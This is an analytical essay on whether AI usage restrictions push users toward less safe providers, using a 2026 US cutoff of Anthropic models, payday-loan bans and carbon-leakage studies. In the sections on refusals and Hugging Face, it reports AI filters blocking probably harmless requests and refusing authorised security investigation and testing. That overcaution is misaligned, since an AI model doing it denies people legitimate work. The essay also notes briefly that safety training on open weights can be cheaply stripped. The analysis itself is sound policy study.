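# Do strict AI usage restrictions push demand toward less safe providers?

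## What is being restricted, and what counts as displacement

A usage restriction on AI is any rule by a state, an AI company or an employer that stops some people from using an AI service or some of its functions. It is usually meant to prevent harm, such as cyberattacks or leaks of personal data. But people who lose a service still have the task they used it for, and some take that task to a supplier the rule does not cover. If enough people do this and those suppliers are less safe, the rule could increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Economists have studied the same concern about interest rate caps for decades. For AI, most of the evidence dates from 2023 or later.

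On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The 37th attempt failed with an error message that read in part "Please use Opus 4.8", an older Claude model.

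A developer in that position could follow the suggestion, wait, or use GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released at around that time. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models on several benchmarks. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are hosted models, which run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control and can be switched off there. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them, and neither Zhipu nor any government can recall the copies.

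Displacement is use that a restriction stops in one place and that reappears with a provider the restriction does not reach, so only the move to GLM-5.2 counts. Climate economists call the equivalent "leakage", as when a factory moves to a country without a carbon tax. The displacement rate is the share of stopped use that reappears this way. Suppose a cutoff stops 100 requests a day, and users send 50 of them to an older model from the same company, send 20 to a downloaded Chinese model and drop the other 30. The displacement rate is 0.2.

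Real cases are harder to classify. The June order named only Anthropic, so a developer who switched to a model from OpenAI, its main American rival, had in a narrow sense escaped it. But OpenAI answers to the same government and soon afterwards agreed to let it approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6, so it seems more sensible to group that switch with the move to Opus 4.8. Displacement is also hard to separate from switching over price. Hürriyet Daily News notes that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Someone who would have left in July anyway to save money is not displaced by a cutoff in June, but would look the same on a usage chart as someone who was.

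### Who restricts AI, and what they stop

| Restriction | Who imposes it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Government cutoff | A state | A whole model or service, or its use by a class of people |
| Regional block | The provider | Use from certain countries |
| Vetted access | The provider, sometimes with a government's approval | Use by anyone outside an approved list |
| Refusal | The provider, through training and filters | Certain requests, while the rest of the service keeps working |
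| Workplace ban | An employer | Use for work or on work devices |
| Age limit | A state or the provider | Use by minors of a service or some of its functions |
| Ban on foreign services | A state | Use of products from particular countries |

A rule's legal form can be a poor guide to its effect. The June order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the two models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that, in practice, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy.

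A single restriction can also come from several parties. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, describes how Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic's models in April and June 2026. To the bankers this was a workplace ban, but the banks were applying a strict reading of Anthropic's terms of use, which reflect Washington's limits on China's access to American AI. Whether a banker can get around the rule with a personal account at home depends on which of these parties is checking.

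Vetted access can allow a model with fewer safeguards to return before one with more. Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that the Commerce Secretary had cleared Mythos 5 for that group while Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 could be more permissive because its access was limited to vetted users.

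Refusals count as restrictions because they stop some use and can send it elsewhere, even though the customer keeps the account and most requests still go through. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model refusals as something that can affect which AI model a person chooses. Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, because it expected a wide margin to catch more of the harmful ones.

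Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran into such filters in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its systems. Its staff needed an AI model to analyse large volumes of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in authorised security testing, where vendors regularly refuse work that the client has approved in writing.

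Bans on foreign services differ from other restrictions because they often target the very products that other restrictions push people towards. In July 2026, nearly 200 American startups urged the Trump administration not to block Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). If they were right, users would move to hosted models with more safeguards, so restrictions would not always push people towards something riskier. By October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found procurement bans and technical measures against copying but no general prohibition.

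### Where the use can go

Someone who loses access has five options. The easiest is usually to switch to another hosted model under the same rules. They can also run an open-weight model, which takes more work or better hardware, though free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compact versions on ordinary computers. A third option is to use a foreign company's hosted model through its API, the interface through which software sends paid requests. They can also buy access from an unofficial reseller, who holds an account where the service is allowed and sells access where it is not. Finally, they can do the task without AI, or not do it.

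An open-weight model and a foreign API differ in where the model runs, and the same model can be available both ways. A developer can download DeepSeek's weights or send requests to DeepSeek's own servers in China. An intermediate option is to use an American hosting company that runs the Chinese weights and can log or filter what passes through. A statistic showing that people "moved to Chinese models" doesn't distinguish between these options, which have quite different consequences for safety.

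### Three meanings of "less safe"

People who warn about less safe providers tend to have one of three things in mind.

Some people call a provider less safe if it has weaker safeguards against misuse, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that prevent harmful use. A company that hosts its model can add a filter after a problem comes to light, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, or close an abuser's account. Nobody can do either for a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply reverse the safety training.

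Amodei's company sells closed models, and many people in the industry disagree with him. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed, grants that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open models let many more people find and fix faults. This disagreement is about which design is safer over time, and it does not settle what happens when a particular user leaves a filtered service for an unfiltered copy.

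"Less safe" can also mean that a supplier treats its users worse, by mishandling their data or misrepresenting what it sells. A reseller sits between the customer and the model, so it can read every request and quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.

The remaining meaning is less accountability, where a regulator or court is less able to make the supplier answer for what it does. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) worries mostly that activity moves out of channels that someone can at least partly audit. A foreign API provider is accountable to its own government, which may be little help to a user in another country, and an anonymous reseller may not be accountable to anyone.

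Whether a move is "less safe" depends on which meaning of the term is used, since the same move can be worse in one sense and better in another. When Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, it no longer had the commercial providers' filters and monitoring, which counts as weaker safeguards. But its data was better protected than with the hosted models, because no attacker data and none of the stolen credentials left its own systems. Hugging Face was also still a known company subject to ordinary law.

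### Payday loans and interest caps

Lending has the longest record of what people do when a restriction removes a product they use. A payday loan is a small loan, typically a few hundred dollars, due in full on the borrower's next payday. The borrower pays a flat fee and either leaves a post-dated cheque or authorises a bank withdrawal.

A common fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 15%. A year has about 26 two-week periods, so the annual percentage rate is 26 × 15% = 390%. This calculation ignores compounding, and few borrowers plan to keep a payday loan for a year. The rate does describe a borrower who cannot repay the $100 and pays the fee again every two weeks. After a year, they have paid $390 and still owe the original $100.

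An interest cap, or usury cap, is a legal maximum on the rate a lender may charge. Many American states set theirs at 36% a year, which allows a fee of about $1.38 on a two-week payday loan of $100, where the lender used to charge $15. If a lender makes a hundred such loans and two borrowers never repay, it loses $200 and collects about $136 in fees from the other 98, before paying rent or staff. On a $2,000 loan repaid monthly over two years, the same cap allows roughly $830 in interest, which can support a business. So a 36% cap leaves larger and longer loans on the market but effectively bans payday loans, provided that the law counts fees as interest. Illinois's 2021 cap includes all fees.

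Campaigners treat the cap as a ban too. *After Payday Loans* (2021), a brief from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group, lists Montana, New Hampshire and South Dakota as "payday free" from the year each adopted a 36% cap. It gives the same label to Georgia, which prohibits the loans outright.

Lending is an imperfect comparison for AI because a bad loan mainly hurts the borrower. In lending, "less safe" therefore nearly always refers to treatment of the user or to accountability. Many AI restrictions exist mainly to prevent misuse against third parties, which has hardly any counterpart in lending.

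### The two claims

One side holds that restriction moves demand to worse suppliers. *We did say this would happen*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, makes a very strong version of this argument about lending. It argues that people who need small, expensive loans will still need them after a ban, and that only lenders who ignore the law will remain. It recommends inventing a better product first and letting that drive out the bad one.

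Gomes makes a more conditional argument about AI. If a government restricts access "without governed alternatives", he expects unapproved use through informal channels, more dependence on foreign cloud services, and a shift in demand to providers outside Western regulation. If the government also offers a monitored and subsidised alternative, he expects more activity to stay where someone can audit it, though determined evaders would still leave. Without attaching this condition, Lo predicts that most foreigners who lose access to America's best models will switch to cheaper Chinese ones that are good enough.

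The opposing claim is that restriction mostly reduces use. NCLC argues that when payday lenders leave a state, former borrowers rework their budgets, negotiate payment plans with utility companies, borrow from relatives, or turn to credit cards and pawnshops. It says they do not go to illegal internet lenders in large numbers. On this view, much of the demand existed because the loans were so easy to get. But NCLC treats a pawnshop loan as a coping strategy, when it is also credit from a lender that the cap may not cover. By the definition above, some of what NCLC counts as adaptation is displacement, though possibly to something less harmful.

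In AI, the claim is usually narrower and concerns dangerous uses. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* holds that a developer can mostly mitigate the risk from a dangerously capable model by keeping its weights private, even while still offering access to the model. It also acknowledges costs, including the loss of outside safety research that requires the weights. Other researchers want a deliberate gap between closed and open releases, which a critical article, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, describes as "precautionary friction". The reasoning is that most would-be misusers are neither skilled nor persistent, so each added obstacle deters some of them.

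Both claims can be true for different people. A restriction can do good on balance despite a lot of displacement if the harm it prevents among those who stop outweighs the extra harm from those who move, so it matters a great deal who moves. Mishcon de Reya expects restrictions on weights to hinder less capable attackers but do very little against anyone able to train a model or steal one. Amodei, who wants mandatory safety testing for all highly capable models, opposes banning American companies from using open-weight models because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

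## How much displacement makes a restriction backfire

### When a price ceiling removes the loan

The effect of an interest cap depends on whether it is above or below the rate a lender needs to break even. A one-year loan of $1,000 might cost the lender another $100 in funding and administration. If one borrower in twenty repays nothing, the lender has to charge about 16% to break even. If one in four repays nothing, the break-even rate is about 47%, because the other three have to cover the loss. Under a 36% cap, the lender would collect an average of $1,020 on each of these riskier loans after spending $1,100, so it stops making them but keeps lending to the safer borrowers.

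If the lender had been charging risky borrowers 60%, a 50% cap, by contrast, would lower their rate and still leave a small profit, so the lender would keep lending to them. People who favour caps tend to think this case is common. In *Examining Arguments Made by Interest Rate Cap Advocates*, Miller and Black (2016) reject the argument that small lenders earn abnormally high profits.

*The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses the same model, with separate supply curves for high-risk and low-risk borrowers. It also accounts for the fixed cost of making a loan. If the capped interest on risky loans does not cover that cost, lenders may refuse all high-risk borrowers, which economists call credit rationing. These borrowers also tend to want the small loans that a cap makes unprofitable.

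Few AI restrictions set a price, but a rule can make some customers too expensive to serve. If the provider can't tell those customers from the rest, the rule harms other customers too. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality the way lenders sort borrowers by credit score, so the June 2026 order also cut off Americans.

### Lost supply and displaced demand

Miller and Black share the Adam Smith Institute's view that borrowers will keep looking for small loans after a cap. The price-ceiling model predicts a shortage, meaning that some people want a loan at the capped rate and cannot get one, but it doesn't establish that they will keep looking. Whether they then borrow elsewhere depends on what other loans are available, which the model doesn't cover.

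Two products are substitutes if people who lose one use more of the other. They are complements if people use them together, so that losing one reduces use of the other. Payday borrowers who lose access to payday loans might go to a pawnshop instead, or they might pawn less because they had been pawning things to repay those loans. Similarly, a developer might use Claude to plan a job and a cheap open-weight model to carry out the routine steps. A restriction that takes away Claude may then reduce the developer's use of the open-weight model instead of increasing it.

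Even when a substitute exists, some users may be unable to use it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). A small company can download the weights but may have to pay a host to run them.

Prices give some idea of how closely open models substitute for closed ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that many users keep paying several times the open-model price for closed models, and infers that switching is costly. Their willingness to pay more is good evidence that they prefer closed models, but weaker evidence about what they would do if closed models became unavailable, since they might use an open model rather than nothing.

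### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction stops N units of use, each of which caused harm h_in at the restricted provider. A share d of that use, the displacement rate, reappears with outside providers and causes harm h_out per unit. This use caused N × h_in of harm before the restriction and causes d × N × h_out after it. Total harm rises only if

d × h_out > h_in, or equivalently d > h_in / h_out.

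The break-even displacement rate is one divided by the relative harm, h_out / h_in. Say 1,000 users each caused one unit of harm, and 200 of them move (a rate of 0.2). If the relative harm is 3, total harm falls from 1,000 to 600. If it is 6, total harm rises to 1,200. At this rate, the restriction reduces harm as long as outside use is less than five times as harmful as inside use.

If outside providers are no worse than the restricted one, total harm cannot rise, however many people switch. Showing that a restriction backfires therefore requires evidence on both displacement and relative harm, and both must refer to the same kind of harm. For example, a reseller that reads its customers' data may have a relative harm that is high for privacy but near 1 for cyberattacks.

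### When users differ

The calculation above treats all users alike. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 stopped users cause no harm and the other 10 cause 100 units each. Most of the harmless users give up when they lose access, while most of the harmful ones look for another provider, where the relative harm is 1.5.

| Group | Users stopped | Harm per user before | Share who move | Number who move | Total harm before | Total harm after |
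|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 990 | 0 | 10% | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 10 | 100 | 80% | 8 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 (average) | 10.7% | 107 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Only 107 people move, a displacement rate of 0.107, but harm rises to 1,200 because they include nearly everyone responsible for most of the harm. With a relative harm of 1.5, the break-even rate is 0.67, so the simple condition wrongly predicts that harm will fall to about 160.

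The condition is correct again if we weight each user by the harm they cause. Users who cause 80% of the harm moved, so harm rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

The average can also mislead in the other direction. If 80% of the harmless users and only 10% of the harmful ones move to outside providers, 793 people leave, and the simple condition would predict a rise in harm to about 1,190. Actual harm falls to 150, because only one harmful user moved. Charts and surveys that count accounts or requests measure the unweighted rate, so they can't distinguish these two cases without information about who moved.

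### Lost value, growing supply and delay

A restriction that reduces harm can still be a net loss, because harmless users who stop using AI lose its benefits. In the first example, with a relative harm of 3, harm fell by 400 units and 800 people stopped. If each of them lost a benefit worth more than half a unit of harm, the restriction did more damage than it prevented. The people who moved to another provider may also be paying more or getting worse results.

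The displacement rate can also change over time. Commey reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 evaluations, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months. If the gap keeps narrowing, a cutoff that displaced few people in its first year may displace many more in its third.

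*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models growth in outside supply, but for countries that develop AI rather than customers who use it. In its illustrative figures, a country six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that pauses, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts two years later, it catches up in under six months because computing power has kept growing. Two of the model's domestic safety rules lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the global risk when the follower keeps racing.

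A restriction may only delay some of the harm it seems to prevent. An attacker who needs six months to find another model causes no harm during those months but may cause the usual amount afterwards. A study that measures displacement after four weeks would count that attacker as stopped.

Delay still helps if defenders use the time. Commey's formula gives the chance that selected defenders, given a model early, deploy their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before a public release one year later. If defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year, the chance is roughly 70%. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, it is 11%, and postponing the public release indefinitely barely raises it.

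### What climate economists found

Economists have studied leakage for longer and in more depth in climate policy. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, splits an industry's leakage rate into three parts. Two of them match the terms of the break-even condition: how dirty the exempt firms are compared with the regulated ones, and how much of the lost output the exempt firms replace. If regulated firms reduce emissions only by cutting output, the leakage rate is the product of these two. At a rate of 1 the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 1 it raises them.

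The remaining part of Ritz's analysis is that regulated firms may also reduce their emissions per unit. Suppose they make 100 units, with one tonne of emissions each, and respond to a carbon price by making 10 fewer. Exempt firms add 5 units at 1.5 tonnes each, which cancels 7.5 of the 10 tonnes saved, or 75%. If the regulated firms also cut their emissions per unit by 10%, they save 19 tonnes, and the same 7.5 tonnes cancels only 39% of the saving. Similarly, if an AI company adds a filter for all its customers, some leave, but the filter could also make the remaining use safer. A calculation that covers only the customers who left would miss this benefit.

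Ritz predicts how much output moves using a Cournot model, a standard description of an industry with a few large firms. Each firm sells the same product and chooses how much to make, given what its rivals make. When regulated firms face a new carbon cost, they produce less, the price rises, and exempt firms expand. Under fairly weak conditions, exempt firms replace more than half of the lost output. For one type of European sheet steel, Ritz estimates leakage of around 75% if regulated mills cannot become cleaner, and at least 25–30% if they cut emissions per unit by less than a fifth.

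Displacement can offset most of a restriction's benefit without making it backfire. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) simulates a carbon market for the power plants that supply California. In the simulation, higher emissions from exempt plants outside the state offset 62–65% of the reductions at regulated plants. Total emissions still fell by about 3%, compared with 9–10% if the rule had covered every plant. The paper's 2008 version estimates that the partial rule costs more than twice as much per ton of emissions avoided as a rule with full coverage.

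In Fowlie's theory, emissions rise only if the exempt firms are a good deal dirtier than the regulated ones. If they are cleaner, a partial rule can cut emissions by more than a complete one, because business shifts to them. Whether a rule backfires also depends on its other economic effects. *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) finds, in a model of the American cement industry, that a carbon price equal to the full damage from emissions can leave society worse off, because it pushes production abroad and worsens the effects of weak competition at home.

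These leakage rates probably shouldn't be carried over to AI. Ritz finds that leakage can be much lower when products differ, and AI models differ in quality and take work to replace, whereas buyers of steel or electricity hardly care who made it. The climate estimates also disagree. According to Ritz, most models of whole economies give rates of 5–40%, but one that includes factory relocation gives 50–130%. Measured leakage has sometimes been lower. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) cites a study of trade flows by Naegele and Zaklan that found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing.

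Bitcoin mining is closer to AI in that it is computing work that can move between countries. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases in which a ban would raise total emissions because mining would move to places with dirtier electricity. These cases combine easy movement with high relative harm, which makes a restriction likely to backfire under the break-even condition.

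### Models of AI regulation

Several recent models of AI safety rules contain no outside provider. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company sells an AI model to several competing firms, and a regulator enforces its rules perfectly. Minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, but very strict ones reduce profits so much that the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy leaves open-weight rivals to future work, so a firm that drops the model does without AI. Because the displacement rate is zero by assumption, the result doesn't show whether strict standards would backfire if firms could switch providers.

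A rule can also backfire when no users switch providers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and the specialist firms that adapt its model. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialists, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialists must meet the standard anyway. The finished product can end up less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can avoid this and leave everyone better off. Tsoy, who uses different assumptions about costs and competition, doesn't find the effect. If the effect does occur in practice, a rise in harm after a new rule would not by itself be evidence of displacement.

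Suppliers may also respond by withholding a product. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines penalties for developers whose models are not open enough. When compliance costs more than the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. When both the penalty and the required openness are too high, the developer releases nothing.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) treats a rule's reach as something governments can change. A company facing a new law can comply, leave the market, or engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business so that a more lenient country's rules apply. If companies evade the law, the government can tolerate it or extend the law across borders. Extending the law may bring an outside provider back under it, but Lancieri warns that this also risks splitting the world into incompatible sets of rules.

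Commey's model comes closest to describing displacement among AI users. It compares keeping a powerful model hosted with releasing its weights, either immediately or after giving selected defenders a head start. When access is restricted, people who want the capability look for a substitute. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find one, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender, so the restriction has held back defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

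Whether to release the model also depends on the opportunistic attackers in Commey's analysis, who misuse a model only if access is easy. They have hardly any other route to the capability, so keeping the model hosted stops nearly all of them. The best policy depends heavily on how much of the harm comes from each type of attacker. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, keeping the model hosted was the best of four policies in 18% of cases. The share was 38% in the quarter of cases with the most opportunistic misuse, and 13% in the quarter where sophisticated attackers found substitutes fastest relative to defenders.

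Commey chose these ranges to illustrate the mechanisms, not as estimates. Widening them raised the overall share from 18% to 32%. In the model, the answer depends on how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute and how many attackers would appear only after an open release, and nobody has measured either.

People can also overstate how unregulated the outside provider is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that Chinese AI is unregulated, noting that China has required security assessments and content reviews for generative AI since July 2023. Some analysts in China expect these rules to slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. But Commey notes that the rules govern public services inside China, not copies of the model weights held abroad.

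## Payday-loan bans in the United States and where borrowers went

American states have banned payday loans at different times, so economists can compare borrowers who lost access to the loans with similar borrowers elsewhere who kept it. In 2006, 11 states prohibited or severely restricted payday lending, and by 2012 another six and the District of Columbia had joined them.

Most studies of these bans use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in borrowing in a state with a new ban to the change over the same period in states that kept their old rules. If payday use falls by 3 percentage points in the state with the ban and by 1 point in the others, researchers attribute the 2-point difference to the ban. This assumes that, without the ban, borrowing would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

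### What else a payday borrower can use

Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016), in *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans*, describe the main alternatives.

| Product | Typical size | Typical cost | What the borrower needs | If the borrower cannot repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday loan | $375 | $15 per $100 for two weeks | A bank account and a steady income | Pays another fee to extend the loan, takes a new one or defaults |
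| Pawnshop loan | $100 | $20 per $100 for a month | An item worth more than the loan | Loses the item |
| Bank overdraft | The shortfall in the account | A fee, usually above a payday lender's charge on small sums | A bank account | The bank may close the account |
| Credit card | Up to the card's limit | 13–14% a year on average, 20–30% for risky borrowers | A card already held, or an adequate credit score | Pays late fees and gets a worse credit score |

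A pawnshop is the closest legal substitute because it also hands over cash at once without checking credit scores. Borrowing $100 for a month costs $20 at a pawnshop, compared with $30 for two successive payday loans. But pawn loans are smaller, and some people won't risk losing a possession.

Bhutta and colleagues also cite evidence that pawnshop loans can supplement payday loans as well as replace them. Skiba and Tobacman found in 2007 that applicants who were narrowly refused a payday loan were more likely to pawn something within two days, but not later. Carter found in 2015 that payday borrowers used pawnshops more in states that let them extend their loans without limit, and concluded that some were pawning to pay the fees.

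### Pawnshops after the bans in Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire

The best direct evidence comes from a federal survey of about 45,000 households. Respondents reported whether anyone in their household had used a payday lender, a pawnshop or a rent-to-own shop (which supplies furniture or electronics on credit) in the past year. Bhutta and colleagues compared the answers from January 2009 with those from June 2011. Between those dates, a 36% cap on payday loans took effect in New Hampshire; in Arizona, where an exemption for payday lenders expired; and in Montana, where voters approved the cap. The researchers adjusted for household income, age and education, and for each state's unemployment and average income.

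In states where payday loans were legal, 3.2% of households typically used them. The bans cut that share by 2.8 percentage points, or 88%. Pawnshop use rose by 1.6 points, or 60%, from its usual level of 2.7%. Rent-to-own use barely changed. The share of households using at least one of the three fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

For every 100 households that stopped using payday loans, about 57 more households used a pawnshop, a displacement rate of roughly 0.57.

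The fall of only 0.4 points in the share of households using any of the three products does not establish that displacement was complete. The changes for the separate products add up to a larger fall, 1.3 points, because fewer households used more than one product. A household that had used both a payday lender and a pawnshop, and then lost the payday lender, still counts as a user of high-interest credit even if it borrowed much less. The 0.4-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 0.7. A fall of 1.5 points would be half the size of the drop in payday use.

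The survey also counted households rather than dollars. If each household took out one loan of average size, the extra pawn loans would replace only about 15% of the lost payday lending. But many households borrow several times a year, and the survey didn't record how often, so the true figure could be quite different.

Some of the borrowing that stopped seems to have been less urgent. After the bans, the share of households that used high-interest credit to make up for lost income rose by 1.1 percentage points, while fewer borrowed for childcare, gifts or luxuries. There was no clear change in borrowing for basic living expenses, the most common reason. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that people reluctant to pawn their belongings may do so only in an emergency.

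Households with incomes below $50,000 reduced their overall use of high-interest credit by about 1.1 points. Their payday use fell by 3.6 points, while their pawnshop use rose by only 1.4. Richer households showed no net fall. The paper calls the first group "low-income", but $50,000 was about the average income in the survey. Payday users averaged about $39,000, so the group with the net fall probably includes most payday borrowers.

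The shift to pawnshops also lasted. In the June 2013 survey, payday use was still 2.1 points lower than it would have been without the bans, and pawnshop use was 1.8 points higher.

Borrowers did not move to cheaper mainstream credit. Bhutta and colleagues studied the District of Columbia's 2008 ban along with the other three, using credit-bureau records from 2006 to 2012. They found no increase in credit cards, store cards or loans from consumer finance companies. Among people with credit scores below 600, who most resemble payday borrowers, the share with any of these debts fell by 2.8 percentage points, from a typical level of 57%. This contradicts NCLC's suggestion that former payday borrowers turn to credit cards, at least as a common response.

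It is less clear why they didn't. In the 2011 survey, only 16% of payday users said they had chosen a payday loan because they did not qualify for a bank loan. More than half said payday loans were easier or faster to get, or that the shops had better hours or locations. But an earlier study by Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman found that most customers had used up their available credit by the time they first applied for a payday loan.

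The main weakness of the survey results is that they depend on Arizona, by far the largest of the three states. Without it, the estimated effects are indistinguishable from zero. Only one survey was done before the bans, so nobody can check whether pawnshop use was already growing faster in Arizona than elsewhere. People were also asked different questions about pawnshops: in 2009, how often they sold items there, and in 2011, whether they had pawned something because they needed cash. This change affected every state, so the comparison should remove most of its effect. The survey did not cover loans from relatives or loan sharks.

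A second survey gives similar results, though it is only partly independent confirmation because Arizona is in both studies. Dasgupta and Mason (2019), in *The Effect of Interest Rate Caps on Bankruptcy*, studied the same three states and Arkansas, using more than 54,000 responses from 2009, 2012 and 2015. Payday loan use fell by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 12.5%. Pawnshop use and late credit card payments rose, but overdrafts, cash advances on credit cards and petty crime did not change significantly. Respondents reported payday loans from the previous five years, so those answering in 2012 could include loans from before a ban, which would make the drop look smaller.

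Dasgupta and Mason pay particular attention to New Hampshire because its neighbours, including Quebec, already restricted payday loans, so residents could not simply drive across the border to a lender. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, Dasgupta and Mason built a weighted mix of other states whose bankruptcy rates had followed New Hampshire's before 2009. Compared with this mix, bankruptcies rose after the ban and later fell, but the overall difference could easily have been due to chance. Hawaii made up 74% of the mix for total bankruptcies, and it may not be a good guide to New Hampshire.

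### Overdrafts, late bills and tax-refund loans

People can also borrow by overdrawing a bank account or leaving a bill unpaid. Zinman's 2010 study found more of both after Oregon limited payday-loan charges to $10 per $100 borrowed. Fewer than a quarter of the state's payday shops remained a year later. According to summaries by Bhutta and colleagues and by Dasgupta and Mason, Zinman surveyed borrowers in Oregon and in neighbouring Washington, which had no such limit. Soon after the change, Oregon residents were about 30% less likely to use a payday loan than the comparison with Washington implied. They were also more likely to bounce cheques and to expect to pay bills late.

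The evidence on forced account closures is conflicting. Banks nearly always close accounts because of repeated overdrafts and bounced cheques, so closures are an indirect measure of both. Bhutta and colleagues found that closures rose by about 0.2 percentage points after the bans in Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire, a large increase compared with the usual rate of 0.15% a year. But the result was only weakly significant, and it had disappeared by the 2013 survey. Campbell, Martínez-Jerez and Tufano found that forced closures fell in Georgia after a payday-loan ban.

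Payday loans could plausibly both prevent and cause overdrafts. A loan can cover a shortfall that would otherwise overdraw the account. But if the borrower's pay doesn't cover the debt, the lender can overdraw the account by cashing the borrower's cheque or withdrawing the money. Because a ban removes both effects, overdrafts might rise at first, when people have just lost a source of cash, and fall once the old debts are gone. The fading effect in Bhutta and colleagues' data fits this explanation, though their estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

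Galperin and Weaver (2014), in *Payday Lending Regulation and the Demand for Alternative Financial Services*, found that payday-loan bans reduced demand for refund anticipation loans, another expensive type of loan. These were advances on tax refunds, arranged by tax preparers for a fee of about $100. Federally regulated banks made the loans, so state payday bans did not affect their supply, and the tax authorities recorded every request. Galperin and Weaver compared neighbouring zip codes on opposite sides of state borders from 2006 to 2010, while five states and the District of Columbia were introducing bans. They looked only at recipients of a tax credit for low-paid workers.

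After a ban, the share of these taxpayers who asked for a refund loan fell by 1.3 percentage points. Galperin and Weaver describe this as a 4.8% drop, but based on the average share they report, 37.2%, it would be 3.5%. When they used all border zip codes, instead of only pairs with similar numbers of low-income residents, the drop was 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant. People near a border may also have kept borrowing from payday lenders on the other side, which would make the measured effect too small.

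Galperin and Weaver reason that if people took payday loans because they had a sensible need for credit, a ban should have increased demand for refund loans. They interpret the fall in demand as evidence that many borrowers had been stuck in a cycle of debt, and that bans probably helped households on balance. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one product. Refund loans were available only in tax season, to people expecting a refund, so they could hardly replace a payday loan in August. They were much better suited to paying off debts built up over the year. After a ban, a household with no payday debt to clear in January might have stopped taking refund loans but still pawned something in the summer.

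### Ohio's lenders change licences

Ohio passed a 28% cap on payday-loan interest rates in 2008. Quartz's *Banning payday loans sends desperate borrowers running to pawn shops* reports on a study by the economist Stefanie Ramirez, who used state records to count licensed lenders before and after the law. The number of pawnbrokers rose by 97%, small-loan lenders by 153% and second-mortgage lenders by 43%.

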